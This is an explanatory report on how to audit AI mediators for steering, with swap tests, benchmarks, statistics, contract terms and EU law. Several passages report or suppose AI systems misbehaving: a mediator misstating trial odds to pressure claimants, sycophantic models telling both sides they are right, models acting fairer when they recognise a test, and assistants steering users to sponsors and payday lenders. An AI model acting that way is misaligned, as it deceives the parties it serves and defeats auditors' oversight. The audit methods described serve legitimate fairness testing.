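We can learn very little from high satisfaction scores about how the mediator divided the bargaining range, because both parties gain from any settlement within it. Everyone surveyed could therefore be satisfied with a mediator that gives one side nine-tenths of the gain in every case. Manipulation may even raise the scores, if the mediator flatters people.

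Consent is stronger evidence, because signing has consequences. If a claimant has an accurate idea of what a trial would bring, a settlement they freely accept should leave them better off than a trial would. That rules out some serious harms, but it doesn't show that the mediator treated both sides alike.

A signature doesn't show even that much if the mediator has misled the claimant about the trial, as it misled the trusting claimants in the dispute with the capped offer. The parties' agreement becomes weaker evidence of how the mediator behaved as the mediator knows more that they don't.

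Two experiments told participants what the AI had been doing and then asked them again. Salvi and colleagues let participants choose between keeping their book and taking $1, then revealed which books the chatbot had been promoting and repeated the choice. Between 30% and 39% had kept the book at first. Among people whose chatbot had actively promoted books, this share fell by about five percentage points after the reveal. Smith and colleagues revealed the AI's objective at the end, and people's ratings of its advice fell whether or not they had seen notices, so some of their original approval had evidently depended on not knowing the objective. On three of the five ratings, the drop was larger among those who hadn't seen notices.

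After a case closes, a mediation provider could explain to both parties how the mediator chose its proposals and ask whether they would have agreed to that method. If many say no, their original consent is poor evidence that the mediator's steering was legitimate. If they say yes, that is weaker evidence that it was legitimate, because people who have already signed and been paid have good reason not to reopen the question.

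## How to audit an AI mediator for steering

Satisfaction scores and signatures say little about how a mediator divided the bargaining range, so an auditor has to test the mediator's conduct directly. The audit has five steps:

1. Write down what a fair result would be.
2. Build test disputes in which the auditor has set both sides' reservation values.
3. Run swap tests. A swap test runs the same dispute twice with one feature exchanged, such as who pays, and compares what the mediator does.
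4. Read what the mediator told each party in private.
5. Repeat the checks in live use.

The benchmark comes first because an auditor who chooses it after seeing the results can usually find one that the mediator meets.

### Choosing a fairness benchmark

For *MedAIting with the Mediators* (2026), Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues interviewed 21 professional mediators and then sketched how AI agents might fit into their work. They concluded that an agent would have to decide whose values come first among the mediator, the parties, the host institution and the paying client, and that any decision would go against at least one of them. Whoever commissions the audit should state in writing whose values come first.

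**The midpoint of the bargaining range** is $80,000 in the $100,000 dispute. It is easy to understand, but it works badly when the parties can trade one issue for another. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) gives an example with 100 units each of two goods, A and B. One negotiator values a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. Each gets 150 if they split both goods equally, but 200 if each takes all of the good they prefer.

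The **Nash bargaining solution** is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over no agreement. For a single sum of money, it is the same as the midpoint if both sides care only about the average result. With goods A and B, it is the trade that gives each negotiator 200.

It doesn't always pick the most equal deal. Take the dispute over the basketball jersey, where refusing a refund was worth about 39 points to the average seller. If a partial refund counts as half, two of the possible deals compare as follows:

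| Deal | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, and the buyer removes the review | 57 | 30 | 1,710 |
| Partial refund, and the buyer removes the review | 28.5 | 49.5 | 1,411 |

The Nash solution is the full refund, but the partial refund leaves a smaller gap between the two sides. A mediator that proposed full refunds would pass the Nash benchmark but look biased towards buyers if judged by the gap.

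Erdogan and colleagues scored each negotiation by multiplying the Nash product (the product of the two parties' gains) by four and dividing by the square of the range's width, so an equal split scores 1. The score measures how evenly the gains were split, but not which side gained more, so settlements of $72,000 and $88,000 both score 0.36. A mediator that always favoured its payer would get the same score whichever party paid, so the auditor must also record which side gained more.

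**The result under full disclosure** is what the parties would have done if they had known everything the mediator knew. It is the best benchmark for judging what a mediator says about the case. In the dispute with the capped offer, a claimant who knew that the claim was strong would refuse $50,000, so each settlement of a strong claim for that amount shows the effect of the mediator knowing more than the claimant.

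Full disclosure is harder to use as a benchmark for amounts, because fully informed bargainers can still settle almost anywhere in the range. When Erdogan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 agents each other's exact limits and allowed one offer and one reply, sellers took 97.3% of the gain if they made the offer and 0.4% if the buyer did. Full disclosure may also set too high a standard for the settlement rate. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that private information can block deals that would benefit both sides, so a mediator isn't to blame for every such failure.

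The midpoint suits a dispute over one sum, the Nash solution suits a dispute over several issues, and full disclosure suits forecasts and advice. All three reveal bias that a swap test cannot. For example, a mediator that always proposes $72,000, whoever pays, passes a swap test because it treats every payer alike, but it still favours respondents.

### Building disputes with known limits

The auditor writes a private brief for each side, with its evidence, its trial costs and the worst terms it would accept (its limit). The mediator has to get this information in the normal way, through intake chats and votes. Because the auditor set both limits, the auditor knows where every proposal falls between them. For example, a proposal of $78,500 is 42.5% of the way from the claimant's limit to the respondent's.

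*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind for agents that negotiate prices. Each of 13 agents went through the same 1,800 negotiations against a program with a hidden limit, a degree of urgency and a bargaining style. The program follows fixed rules. If the opponent had been another language model, nobody could have told which of the two caused a poor result. The leading models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much of the bargaining range they won, which a comparison of settlement rates would have missed.

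TERMS-Bench also includes negotiations with no bargaining range, where any agreement is a mistake. A mediator audit needs some of these too, but the parties' limits must be ones that honest advice couldn't change. Two parties who are both too optimistic about a trial may rightly settle once the mediator corrects them. But a respondent who has only $80,000 should not settle with a claimant whose own insurer will pay $85,000 if the talks fail.

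Opening offers should be identical in both versions of a dispute. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found that agreements between language models depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what each side valued. If a simulated claimant happened to open lower whenever the respondent paid, the auditor could mistake the effect of the lower offer for bias in the mediator.

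### Four swaps

| What the auditor exchanges | What the swap isolates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The effect of the payer's identity or instructions | Bias that is the same whoever pays |
| Which side each person is on | Favour towards a person or type of party, apart from their legal position | Flattery that both sides receive equally |
| What the mediator knows | How the mediator uses a particular confidence or forecast | What the model already knows or can guess |
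| How sophisticated a party sounds | The effect of style on the terms | Which feature of the style caused the effect |

An audit should swap which party pays for the mediator in two ways. Changing only the statement of who pays shows whether the model favours the party it is told is paying. Moving the payer's whole set-up to the other side, including its instructions, settings and records, also shows the effect of what the payer has added. Neither swap will reveal a bias from the model's training or from the payer's choice of model, because the model is the same before and after. Adding a version in which a court pays helps to show which payer is changing the result.

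An auditor can swap which side each person is on. Suppose an insurer is the respondent and an injured cyclist is the claimant. In the mirrored dispute, the insurer claims $100,000 from the cyclist, with the same odds and costs. If the cyclist gets the worse part of the range both times, the mediator favours the insurer. If the claimant does worse both times, the mediator favours respondents.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran a similar swap on four models. They took 1,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict, and paired each with a version told from the opposing side. They then counted how often a model told both storytellers that they were not at fault. DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of pairs through its developer interface, but in 43.0% on its consumer website. ChatGPT did so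 24 percentage points more often on its website than through its developer interface. An auditor therefore has to test the finished product that the parties use, since a test of the underlying model can overstate or understate how often the product does this.

The same experiment shows a weakness of the side swap. A mediator that privately tells both parties they are right treats them equally, and its proposals may be balanced, but it could be making both more stubborn.

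The audit should also balance the order in which the parties appear, so that each comes first in half the runs. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had 20 models or model settings judge legal disputes on which real appeal judges had disagreed, with the two sides' arguments in random order. They warn that a model can look hard to sway because it can't weigh the arguments and is choosing at random or by position.

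The auditor runs the same dispute with the mediator told neither party's settlement limit, then each limit alone, then both. Suppose proposals average $80,000 when the mediator has neither limit. They fall to $75,000 when it is told that the claimant would accept as little as $70,000, but stay at $80,000 when it is told that the respondent would pay as much as $90,000. That mediator is using the claimant's confidential limit to lower its proposals, but isn't using the respondent's to raise them.

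Erdogan and colleagues varied how much a mediator knew in a trading game. The mediator was a third copy of the model bargaining for the two sides. It proposed trades meant to maximise the total gain, and either side could refuse in private. When the mediator knew both sides' exact values, it came close to the highest possible total. When it knew little, the two sides did better by bargaining directly. This is evidence that mediators need information, but a mediator could reach the same total while giving one side nearly all of it.

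The auditor can't remove everything the mediator knows. A language model has general knowledge of courts, and it may guess from the way a party writes that they are desperate.

One test varies **how sophisticated a party sounds** while keeping the facts and limits the same. One version of the claimant's messages sounds like an experienced claims manager and the other like a nervous first-time claimant. The auditor should write several versions of each. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a test with 14.8 million prompts in which Tonneau and colleagues used different cues for the same social group. The cues' effects on the models' answers only partly overlapped, so the size and even the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), names chosen to signal race also signalled social class. Spelling mistakes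 could similarly suggest youth, haste or a second language.

Adding "I am a lawyer" to a message may not change the mediator's response much. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' wrong opinions whatever expertise the users claimed. How well a party argues probably matters more. Suttle and Lillis had four models write the arguments for each side, and the stronger advocates won 58% to 71% of the time on average. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and over 90% of the time. Giving every advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case changed these gaps only a little, which suggests that presentation mattered as well as legal content. A mediator should respond to a good point that only one side has noticed, so the auditor should change only the wording of a party's points.

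### A payer swap with numbers

Suppose the mediator's proposals in the $70,000 to $90,000 range have a standard deviation of $5,000, so about two-thirds of them fall within $5,000 of the average. The auditor wants to detect a shift of $2,000, a tenth of the range. The usual formula gives the number of runs needed with each payer:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (5,000 ÷ 2,000)² = 98

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real $2,000 shift. Detecting a $1,000 shift would take four times as many runs.

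The auditor does 100 runs with each payer. Proposals average $78,500 when the respondent pays and $81,500 when the claimant pays, a difference of $3,000. The standard error of that difference is $5,000 × √(2 ÷ 100), or about $707, so the 95% interval runs from about $1,600 to $4,400.

The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The mediator follows a different rule depending on who pays, so it fails the third question of the working test. The true shift could be as small as $1,600 or as large as $4,400. At $3,000 a case, claimants in 1,000 disputes would receive $3 million less in total if the respondents paid than if the claimants did.

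The third version, in which a court pays, is needed to check whether the mediator favours each payer by $1,500. The first two averages can't establish this, even though $80,000 is halfway between them. If proposals also averaged $81,500 when a court paid, only the respondent's payment would be making a difference.

A result near zero does not by itself show that a mediator is unbiased. If the difference had been $500, the interval would have run from about −$900 to $1,900, which is consistent with both no bias and a bias of nearly a tenth of the range. An auditor who wants to clear a mediator should set the largest acceptable shift beforehand and check that the whole interval falls within it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this when they tested five models for racial bias in hiring, lending and medical triage. In the models' hiring rankings, they could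 rule out a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study, but they could not rule it out in the rankings for lending or triage.

The study also planted biases of known size in its data to see whether the test would find them. The test measured a planted gap of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. A mediator's auditor can do the same by secretly instructing a copy of the system to lower every proposal by $2,000. If the test misses that bias, finding none in the real system is little evidence that the system is unbiased.

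The runs should cover many disputes, because results from 100 runs of one dispute apply only to that dispute. Using each dispute once with each payer makes the test more efficient. If the two results for a dispute have a correlation of 0.5, about 49 disputes are enough to detect the $2,000 shift. This pairing also prevents a mistake Vohra and Ravikiran found in their own work. One of their checks seemed to show a racial gap of 0.32, but the groups had been attached to different applications, and the gap shrank to 0.01 once they corrected for this.

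### What an average can hide

Suppose 80 of the 100 test claimants have a lawyer and 20 don't. The $3,000 average could then be made up like this:

| Claimants | Average when the respondent pays | Average when the claimant pays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 with a lawyer | $79,500 | $81,500 | $2,000 |
| 20 without a lawyer | $74,500 | $81,500 | $7,000 |
| All 100 | $78,500 | $81,500 | $3,000 |

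For claimants without a lawyer, the gain over going to trial falls from $11,500 to $4,500 when the respondent pays. The interval for this $7,000 loss is wide, from about $3,900 to $10,100, because there were only 20 runs per payer, but even the low end is a larger loss than the overall average.

Opposite effects can also cancel out. If the respondent's payment lowered proposals by $4,000 for half the claimants and raised them by $4,000 for the other half, the average shift would be zero. Detecting a difference between two equal groups takes about four times as many runs as detecting an overall shift of the same size. The auditor should therefore decide in advance which groups matter and include extra disputes for the small ones. *AgentFairBench* tests combinations of race and gender because some harm appears only in one combination. An auditor could similarly test combinations of having a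 lawyer and being the claimant.

The spread of the proposals is also worth checking. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that changes in the average and in the spread can reflect different kinds of unfairness. Proposals might average $80,000 with both payers, but range from $78,000 to $82,000 with one and from $71,000 to $89,000 with the other. Some parties would do very badly with the second payer.

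### Reading the private messages

A mediator can propose the same $80,000 settlement to every party but frighten only the claimant into accepting it, so the auditor has to compare what the mediator told each party.

**Omissions.** The auditor puts facts into the briefs that a party would want to know, such as a waiver of later claims in the other side's offer, and counts how many the mediator points out to each party. The auditor also records terms other than money, because a mediator might divide the money equally but favour its payer on payment dates or confidentiality. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), which tested negotiation advice for job candidates who differed in gender but not in qualifications, classified the employment terms in the models' answers as well as the salaries.

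An AI mediator can steer a negotiation by reality-testing one party more than the other. Thirteen of the 21 mediators Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed said they used caucuses, and one of them asks parties there, "Could you actually pay this?" If the auditor gives each side three equally serious weaknesses, the mediator should raise about the same number with each party.

Counting the weaknesses a mediator raises in each side's case won't show how gently it raised them. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes a person who hid a connection to a defendant. A model that assessed the story from outside called this a breach of duty. When the same person was the user, the model softened its judgement, and it softened it further after learning that the user had been feeling sad. An auditor can ask the mediator's model for an outside assessment of each side's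 case and compare it with what the mediator told that side. If the mediator is much gentler with one party, that party will overestimate its case as it continues bargaining.

**False statements.** In a test dispute, the auditor knows both parties' limits and every offer, so they can check each claim that an offer is final. The auditor also needs to check each forecast against the system's own estimate. If the system estimates 80% but tells the claimant 68%, it has made a false statement, even though nobody can know the result of the trial.

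**Leaked confidences.** To find direct leaks, the auditor mentions a distinctive detail in one caucus, such as a planned move to Lisbon, and searches the other party's messages for it. Indirect leaks are harder to find. The auditor can run the dispute with the claimant's limit at $70,000 and again at $78,000, then check whether someone who reads only the respondent's messages can tell which limit was used in each run.

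A mediator's proposal can reveal one party's confidential limit to the other. Suppose the mediator has a published rule of proposing the exact midpoint between the parties' limits, and the respondent has truthfully given a limit of $90,000. If the mediator proposes $80,000, the respondent can infer that the claimant gave a limit of $70,000. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of $5,000 to the proposal would give the respondent's estimate a standard deviation of $10,000, half the gap between the two limits. But noise makes a single proposal harder to check against the rule, so the auditor needs to test many.

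Language models can do much of the reading in an audit if they are asked specific questions, such as "Did the mediator mention the waiver?", rather than broad ones, such as "Was the mediator fair?" *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's ratings of mediations with those of legal experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.67 on the risk that the dispute would go to court but only 0.36 on how satisfied the parties were, and the experts agreed no better among themselves about satisfaction.

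### What existing tools measure

Two published frameworks simulate whole mediations. One of them, *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), used six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School, with language models playing the parties. It measured how far the parties' positions converged, how quickly the mediator reacted to a setback, and how well it handled problems such as anger or misunderstanding. Among competitive parties, agreement rose by 10.65 percentage points with a mediator designed around theories of mediation, 7.01 with a plain one and 6.83 with none. Among parties who avoided conflict, agreement rose most with no mediator.

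In ProMediate, the rated quality of an intervention had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether agreement then rose faster, so rating a mediator's messages can't replace testing its results. ProMediate doesn't test whether the mediator favours anyone, and its ethics statement leaves preferential treatment to future work. It would be a fairly good base for a partiality test, because each party starts with a ranking of the options. An auditor could add someone who pays the mediator and check whose rankings the final terms satisfy.

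AgentMediation, a framework by Chen and colleagues, has simulated over 14,000 mediations based on 330 real Chinese civil disputes. It scores them for success, satisfaction, consensus and the risk of a lawsuit. When all the parties were accommodating, 97% of mediations succeeded, but the parties were less satisfied than those who compromised (53 against 59 out of 100). Chen and colleagues suggest that accommodating people agree outwardly while remaining unhappy. A biased mediator could easily exploit such people, but the scores combine all the parties, so they don't show who gave way. In the closest thing to a test for bias, legal experts compared simulated mediations of 20 cases with versions reconstructed by human experts, and judged the mediator's awareness of fairness in each. They preferred the reconstruction in 25% of cases and the simulation in 10%, and called the rest a tie.

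*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on hostile arguments from Reddit. Other models scored the answers against principles written for each argument, and the averages ranged only from 7.8 to 8.4 out of 10. The scores cover the tone and fairness of the messages but not how a settlement is divided, because the people arguing had none to divide.

Audits of negotiation agents measure money more carefully. TERMS-Bench records the share of the bargaining range that an agent wins, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents with theoretically rational bargainers on agreement, delay and the share of the possible gain achieved. However, a negotiation agent is supposed to take its owner's side, so a high score is evidence of skill but not of impartiality. The method would work well for mediators if an auditor put the mediator between two of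 TERMS-Bench's programmed bargainers and recorded what each one gained.

None of these tools tests what happens when the payer changes. A good score on one of them shows that a vendor's mediator is competent, but the buyer should still ask for a payer swap.

### Simulated parties and recognised tests

Simulated parties can sound human but bargain differently from people. In a study by Cosentino and colleagues, agents worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, but did not reliably use this to get better terms. Erdogan and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 5 knew only its own limit, it tried to accept deals that were worse than no deal in 8.9% of negotiations. Simulated parties also don't get tired, so a mediator that wins concessions by wearing people down late at night may have no effect on them.

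If both versions of a dispute use the same scripted replies, a difference in the mediator's proposals or messages is good evidence about the mediator. It is much less certain how much that difference would change real settlements, and the auditor would need a study with people to find out. The jersey experiment in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* is a partial model for such a study, though its buyer was software and it didn't vary the payer.

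Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models sets of identical applications that differed only in the applicants' names. The models ranked the applicants equally every time, and when asked an open question about the purpose of the request, they said it was a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the researchers spread the names across applications of varying quality, the models gave that answer only 2% of the time.

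The results depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Given a multiple-choice question, the models labelled 70% of the disguised sets as fairness tests, but also 74% of similar sets that contained no racial comparison. To find out whether a mediator has spotted the test, an auditor should therefore ask an open question in a separate session. The two versions of a dispute should never appear in the same conversation. They should have different names, dates and products, chosen so that the differences don't affect the case, and the files should be as untidy as real ones.

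### Testing in live use

A mediator can pass every laboratory test and still behave differently with real customers, because the provider has changed a setting or because real disputes contain something the test disputes lacked. To check for this, the auditor can place disguised test disputes on the live platform, with trained people playing both parties. The auditor should run each dispute several times, because answers can vary between runs. When Klem and Peters put the same prompt to a consumer website three times, all three answers got the same rating on measures such as softened criticism in only 76% of cases.

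An auditor can also run a payer swap on real disputes. At a chosen point, the auditor gives the case record to a separate copy of the mediator, changes the payer and records what that copy proposes next. The parties never see this proposal, so it doesn't affect them. The method tests only one move at a time, because nobody knows how the parties would have replied, but it uses real people's words and can cover thousands of cases.

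In live cases the auditor usually doesn't know the parties' limits, though votes on earlier proposals narrow them down. The auditor can also compare settlements with the mediator's own forecasts, separately for each payer. The auditor needs to repeat all these checks whenever the provider changes the model or its instructions.

The records are confidential, and an audit could leak them. One solution is to run the auditor's software on the provider's computers and release only totals. Even totals can reveal too much if a group is very small, because if it contains only one dispute, either party could recognise the figures. Removing names and personal details helps, but if the provider also corrects the spelling and vocabulary, the auditor can no longer study how the mediator treats people who write badly. The auditor should choose the sample, because a provider that chooses it can leave out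 awkward cases, as the National Arbitration Forum did with its published results.

The auditor's access depends on the contract and the law. Consent is easiest to get at intake, before anyone has said anything sensitive. Later, a party can release only the records of its own caucus, and the auditor needs both parties' records to compare what the mediator told each side.

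## Terms of appointment, legal duties and remedies

The best time to prevent steering is before anyone has confided in the mediator, because a party who later learns that the other side wrote the mediator's instructions can't take back what they said. The terms of appointment can settle who chooses the mediator, who pays for it, what it may learn and what records it keeps. Each of these terms has drawbacks, and a determined payer can evade most of them one at a time.

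### Choosing and paying for the mediator

If both parties choose the mediator, the provider has to satisfy both of them to be hired again. This works well between companies that mediate often, but a cyclist with one claim has little information to base a choice on. Suppose the cyclist and an insurer must pick from three models whose proposals in cases like the $100,000 dispute average $76,000, $78,000 and $80,000. Only the insurer knows these figures. It strikes out the third model, and the cyclist strikes out one of the other two at random, so the expected average is $77,000. Picking one of the three at random would have given $78,000. An uninformed party can therefore do better with a random draw than by helping to choose, as long as the insurer didn't compile the list.

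Joint selection also takes time, and a party can use it to stall, so the terms should name a court or an independent body to appoint a mediator if the parties can't agree. Joint selection fails when a standard contract already names the mediator. Letting either party reject that mediator without giving a reason once a dispute has arisen would restore some of the value of joint selection.

Splitting the fee removes the most obvious reason for favouritism, but it doesn't make the two sides equally important to the provider. At $299 a mediation, each side pays $149.50, but an insurer with 1,000 cases a year still brings in $299,000 of business, while the cyclist brings in one case. Half the fee may also be too much for a tenant trying to recover a $300 deposit. A fund that all regular users pay into, with cases assigned by rota, would separate payment from results more effectively. Whoever runs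 the rota would need oversight, since the National Arbitration Forum's staff steered cases by choosing who heard them.

### Telling the parties who pays

For an AI mediator, the disclosure that the Model Standards require should cover who pays for it, who can edit its instructions, what goal its developers trained it for and what rule it follows when making proposals. The parties need to hear this before their first private chat.

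Disclosure can backfire, however. The best-known evidence is *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), which asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. When the estimators knew their adviser wanted a high figure, the advisers raised their suggestions by about $4. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, so they ended up further from the truth than people who knew nothing about the conflict.

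Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons why advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may give more biased advice. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect their advice to be discounted, and they may feel less obliged to be fair to someone who has been warned. Software presumably has no such feelings, though its operator might. But a mediator could easily learn to exaggerate, because training that rewards settlements will reinforce whatever behaviour produces them.

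The dispute with the $50,000 capped offer shows how this could happen. The claimant's real chance of winning is 80%, so a trial is worth $70,000. If the mediator says 70% and the claimant believes it, a trial still looks worth $60,000, and the claimant refuses the offer. Now suppose claimants learn that the respondent pays the mediator, and they add 10 points to the mediator's forecasts to correct for bias. A mediator that has adapted to this says 45%. The claimant corrects the figure to 55%, values a trial at $45,000 and accepts the $50,000.

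The coin experiment involved small sums and human advisers, so it doesn't prove that disclosure usually does harm. Hiding who pays the mediator would be worse in any case, since nobody can consent to an arrangement they don't know about. But a warning is much more useful if the party can do more than guess the size of the bias, for example by rejecting the mediator, keeping their limit private or getting a forecast from someone else.

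Disclosing the mediator's exact rule also lets experienced parties exploit it. If the mediator proposes the midpoint between the two stated limits, a respondent who understates its limit by $10,000 lowers the proposal by $5,000.

### Limiting what the mediator learns

The terms of appointment could restrict what a mediator learns, since it can't exploit information it doesn't have. They could stop it from asking the parties for the worst deal they would accept, timing their replies, estimating their mood or carrying information from one case to the next. These restrictions would also make it less useful, because mediators need information to find good trades, as in the trading game that Erdogan and colleagues ran.

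The sensible course is to restrict the information that is most useful for pressuring the parties and least useful for finding terms they can accept. For example, knowing that a customer answers fastest after midnight mostly helps someone who wants to wear them down. By contrast, it helps both sides to know that the customer cares more about an apology than about the last $500.

A ban on asking parties for their limits is easy to evade. Suppose the mediator knows only that a claimant's limit is between $50,000 and $90,000. Each honest vote on a proposal at the midpoint halves that range, so four votes narrow it to $2,500. Adri's process allows up to 15 proposals. The ban therefore also needs a cap on the number of votes, but a cap gives the parties fewer chances to agree.

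### Several proposals, with reasons

A mediator that makes one proposal at a time hides the alternatives. If it has to propose several at once and give a reason for each, the parties can see some of its choices. In the dispute over the basketball jersey, for example, it could propose both a full refund and a partial refund in exchange for taking down the review, and explain which side each version favours.

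Offering several proposals does not by itself protect the parties. Three proposals of $71,000, $72,000 and $73,000, for example, all favour the respondent. An extreme option can also make a lopsided one look moderate. A better requirement would be that one proposal follow a fixed rule, such as an equal split of the gain. Parties also need to be able to check the reasons for the proposals, because an irrelevant calculation can still persuade them. Voting on three sums at once reveals more about a party's limit than voting on one.

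Parties can also ask for a clearer comparison themselves. Maier and colleagues tested four short requests that a customer could add when using a flight-booking assistant with instructions to favour a sponsor. These are the average results for ten open-weight models:

| What the customer added | Recommended the sponsor's dearer flight |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
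| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

The operator's instruction in the system prompt to serve only the customer cut GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%, while the customer's request for a table cut it to zero.

The table may not account for most of the reduction, though. The most successful request also included an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule alone brought the rate down to 2.4%. A clear rule left the model little room to favour anyone. In mediation, both parties would have to agree on such a rule, because an outcome that saves the respondent money costs the claimant money.

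A party can still benefit from asking the mediator for a table of every proposal so far, showing the amount, payment date, claims given up and likely result at trial. The table doesn't have to reveal the other side's limit. But parties have to know to ask for it, and it will leave out any settlement the mediator never proposed. Maier and colleagues also didn't try these requests on the assistants that promoted payday lenders to people short of money. The open-weight models promoted these lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials.

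### Equal access to outside facts

If the mediator draws on past cases or a forecast of the trial, both parties should get the same material at the same time. This prevents the mediator from correcting only one side's optimism, and narrows the information gap between an insurer with thousands of old files and a cyclist with none.

One drawback of full disclosure is that it may prevent some settlements. In the dispute with the capped offer, full disclosure cost the respondent more than silence, so a respondent in that position might refuse to mediate at all. If the respondent would otherwise have raised its offer, both sides are worse off.

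Equal access to information can still give one party an advantage. A payer that chooses the records can supply both parties with the same misleading average. A ten-page forecast is also more useful to a claims manager than to someone who has never read one. The mediator should therefore disclose where its figures come from, how uncertain they are and which records it didn't receive.

### An adviser for each party

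A party with its own adviser, human or software, can check what the mediator says. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested whether people use such help well. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that each valued differently. Everyone played three games: one with an adviser that suggested each move, one with a coach that commented on moves the player had drafted, and one with a delegate that could move for the player without approval. The same language model powered all three, and players could ignore it on any turn.

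| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for future games | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Effect on the group's share of the possible gain, in percentage points | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. People therefore preferred the adviser, although only the delegate seemed to raise the group's gains. That effect is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help, and because the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment.

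How people treated the advice is more relevant to mediation. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often making it smaller than larger. Only 30.5% of those with a coach changed their own offer after its comments. When they had to accept or refuse someone else's offer, they kept to their first decision 96% of the time, even if the coach recommended the opposite. Accepting or refusing is the main thing a party does in mediation, so a claimant could have a good adviser and still take a bad deal. Players had only 60 seconds a turn, and the model used about ten of them, so people with several days to think might listen more.

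A delegate avoids this problem by making the decision itself, but then the party hasn't decided freely with adequate information. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the delegate acts unless its user vetoes the action in time. That may suit small trades, but in a settlement silence should count as refusal, because otherwise someone who misses a message could lose a claim.

Advisers also cost money, and two of them may prolong a dispute that the parties could have settled quickly. A free adviser supplied by the payer would need as much scrutiny as the mediator. An adviser that runs on the same model as the mediator may repeat the mediator's mistakes, and the party would take their matching advice as confirmation.

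### Sealed logs

An AI mediator can keep a far more complete record than a human one. The log should contain the full text the model received, the exact model version, its forecasts, every private message and every change to the instructions. An outside body can hold the log and open it only for an agreed audit or a legal challenge. It can also hold a digital fingerprint of each entry, which would reveal later edits. An examiner could use the log to rerun the dispute with a different payer.

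A single security breach of the mediation log would expose both sides' confidences, and some parties will say less if they know the log exists. The log is also of limited use if the provider has withdrawn the model, because nobody can replay the case. Contracts should therefore require the provider to keep each version of the model running for as long as a party can bring a challenge. They should also say who may read the log, because it cannot protect the parties if nobody has the right to read it.

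### Time to reconsider and independent review

*The Irony of Mediator as Problem Maker* (Tetunic, 2017) mentions Nancy Welsh's proposal that mediated agreements become enforceable only after three days. Such a delay is a direct remedy for haste and fatigue. The tenant who needs a deposit back by Friday and signs at midnight on Thursday can still reconsider on Saturday.

An American statute already requires that people settling age discrimination claims have a reasonable time to consider the agreement, and in 1997 a federal court refused to enforce a settlement from a five-hour mediation for that reason. Without such a statute, a court may enforce the agreement. In 2013 an appeals court held a Florida woman to hers, despite her complaint that the mediator wouldn't let her take it home over the weekend. The court noted that she had had a lawyer.

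A respondent can misuse the delay by agreeing to $80,000 and then threatening to withdraw unless the claimant takes $75,000. One answer is a rule that any withdrawal ends the mediation and bars new offers for a month. The delay also does little to protect a claimant from a mediator that proposed $72,000 when it could have proposed $88,000, because after three days the claimant still doesn't know what the respondent would have paid.

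An independent reviewer could find that out, but only with access to the log. A reviewer who sees only the signed terms will correctly find $72,000 reasonable. Reviewing every case would be expensive, because an hour of a lawyer's time may cost more than the $299 mediation. A provider could instead have the reviewer check a random sample, plus every settlement well below the mediator's own forecast and large settlements by people without lawyers. The reviewer must not depend on the provider or payer for future work, or the wish to be hired again will affect the reviews too.

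### What AI law and guidance require in late 2026

The main binding law written specifically for AI is the European Union's AI Act. It classifies some uses of AI as high-risk and requires measures such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight for them. These uses include helping a court to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to the facts. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution are also high-risk, but only if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

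This condition excludes most mediation. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) place a procedure outside the high-risk class if it ends in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation. Arbitration generally falls within the class because its awards bind the parties. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) calls this a sensible distinction.

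The draft guidelines' reasoning that mediated agreements don't generally have binding legal force is open to question, because a signed settlement is usually an enforceable contract. The guidelines also acknowledge that parties can ask a court to make a mediated agreement enforceable like a judgment, and they leave each case to national law. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of official examples, doesn't resolve the matter because all its examples of dispute-related AI concern courts.

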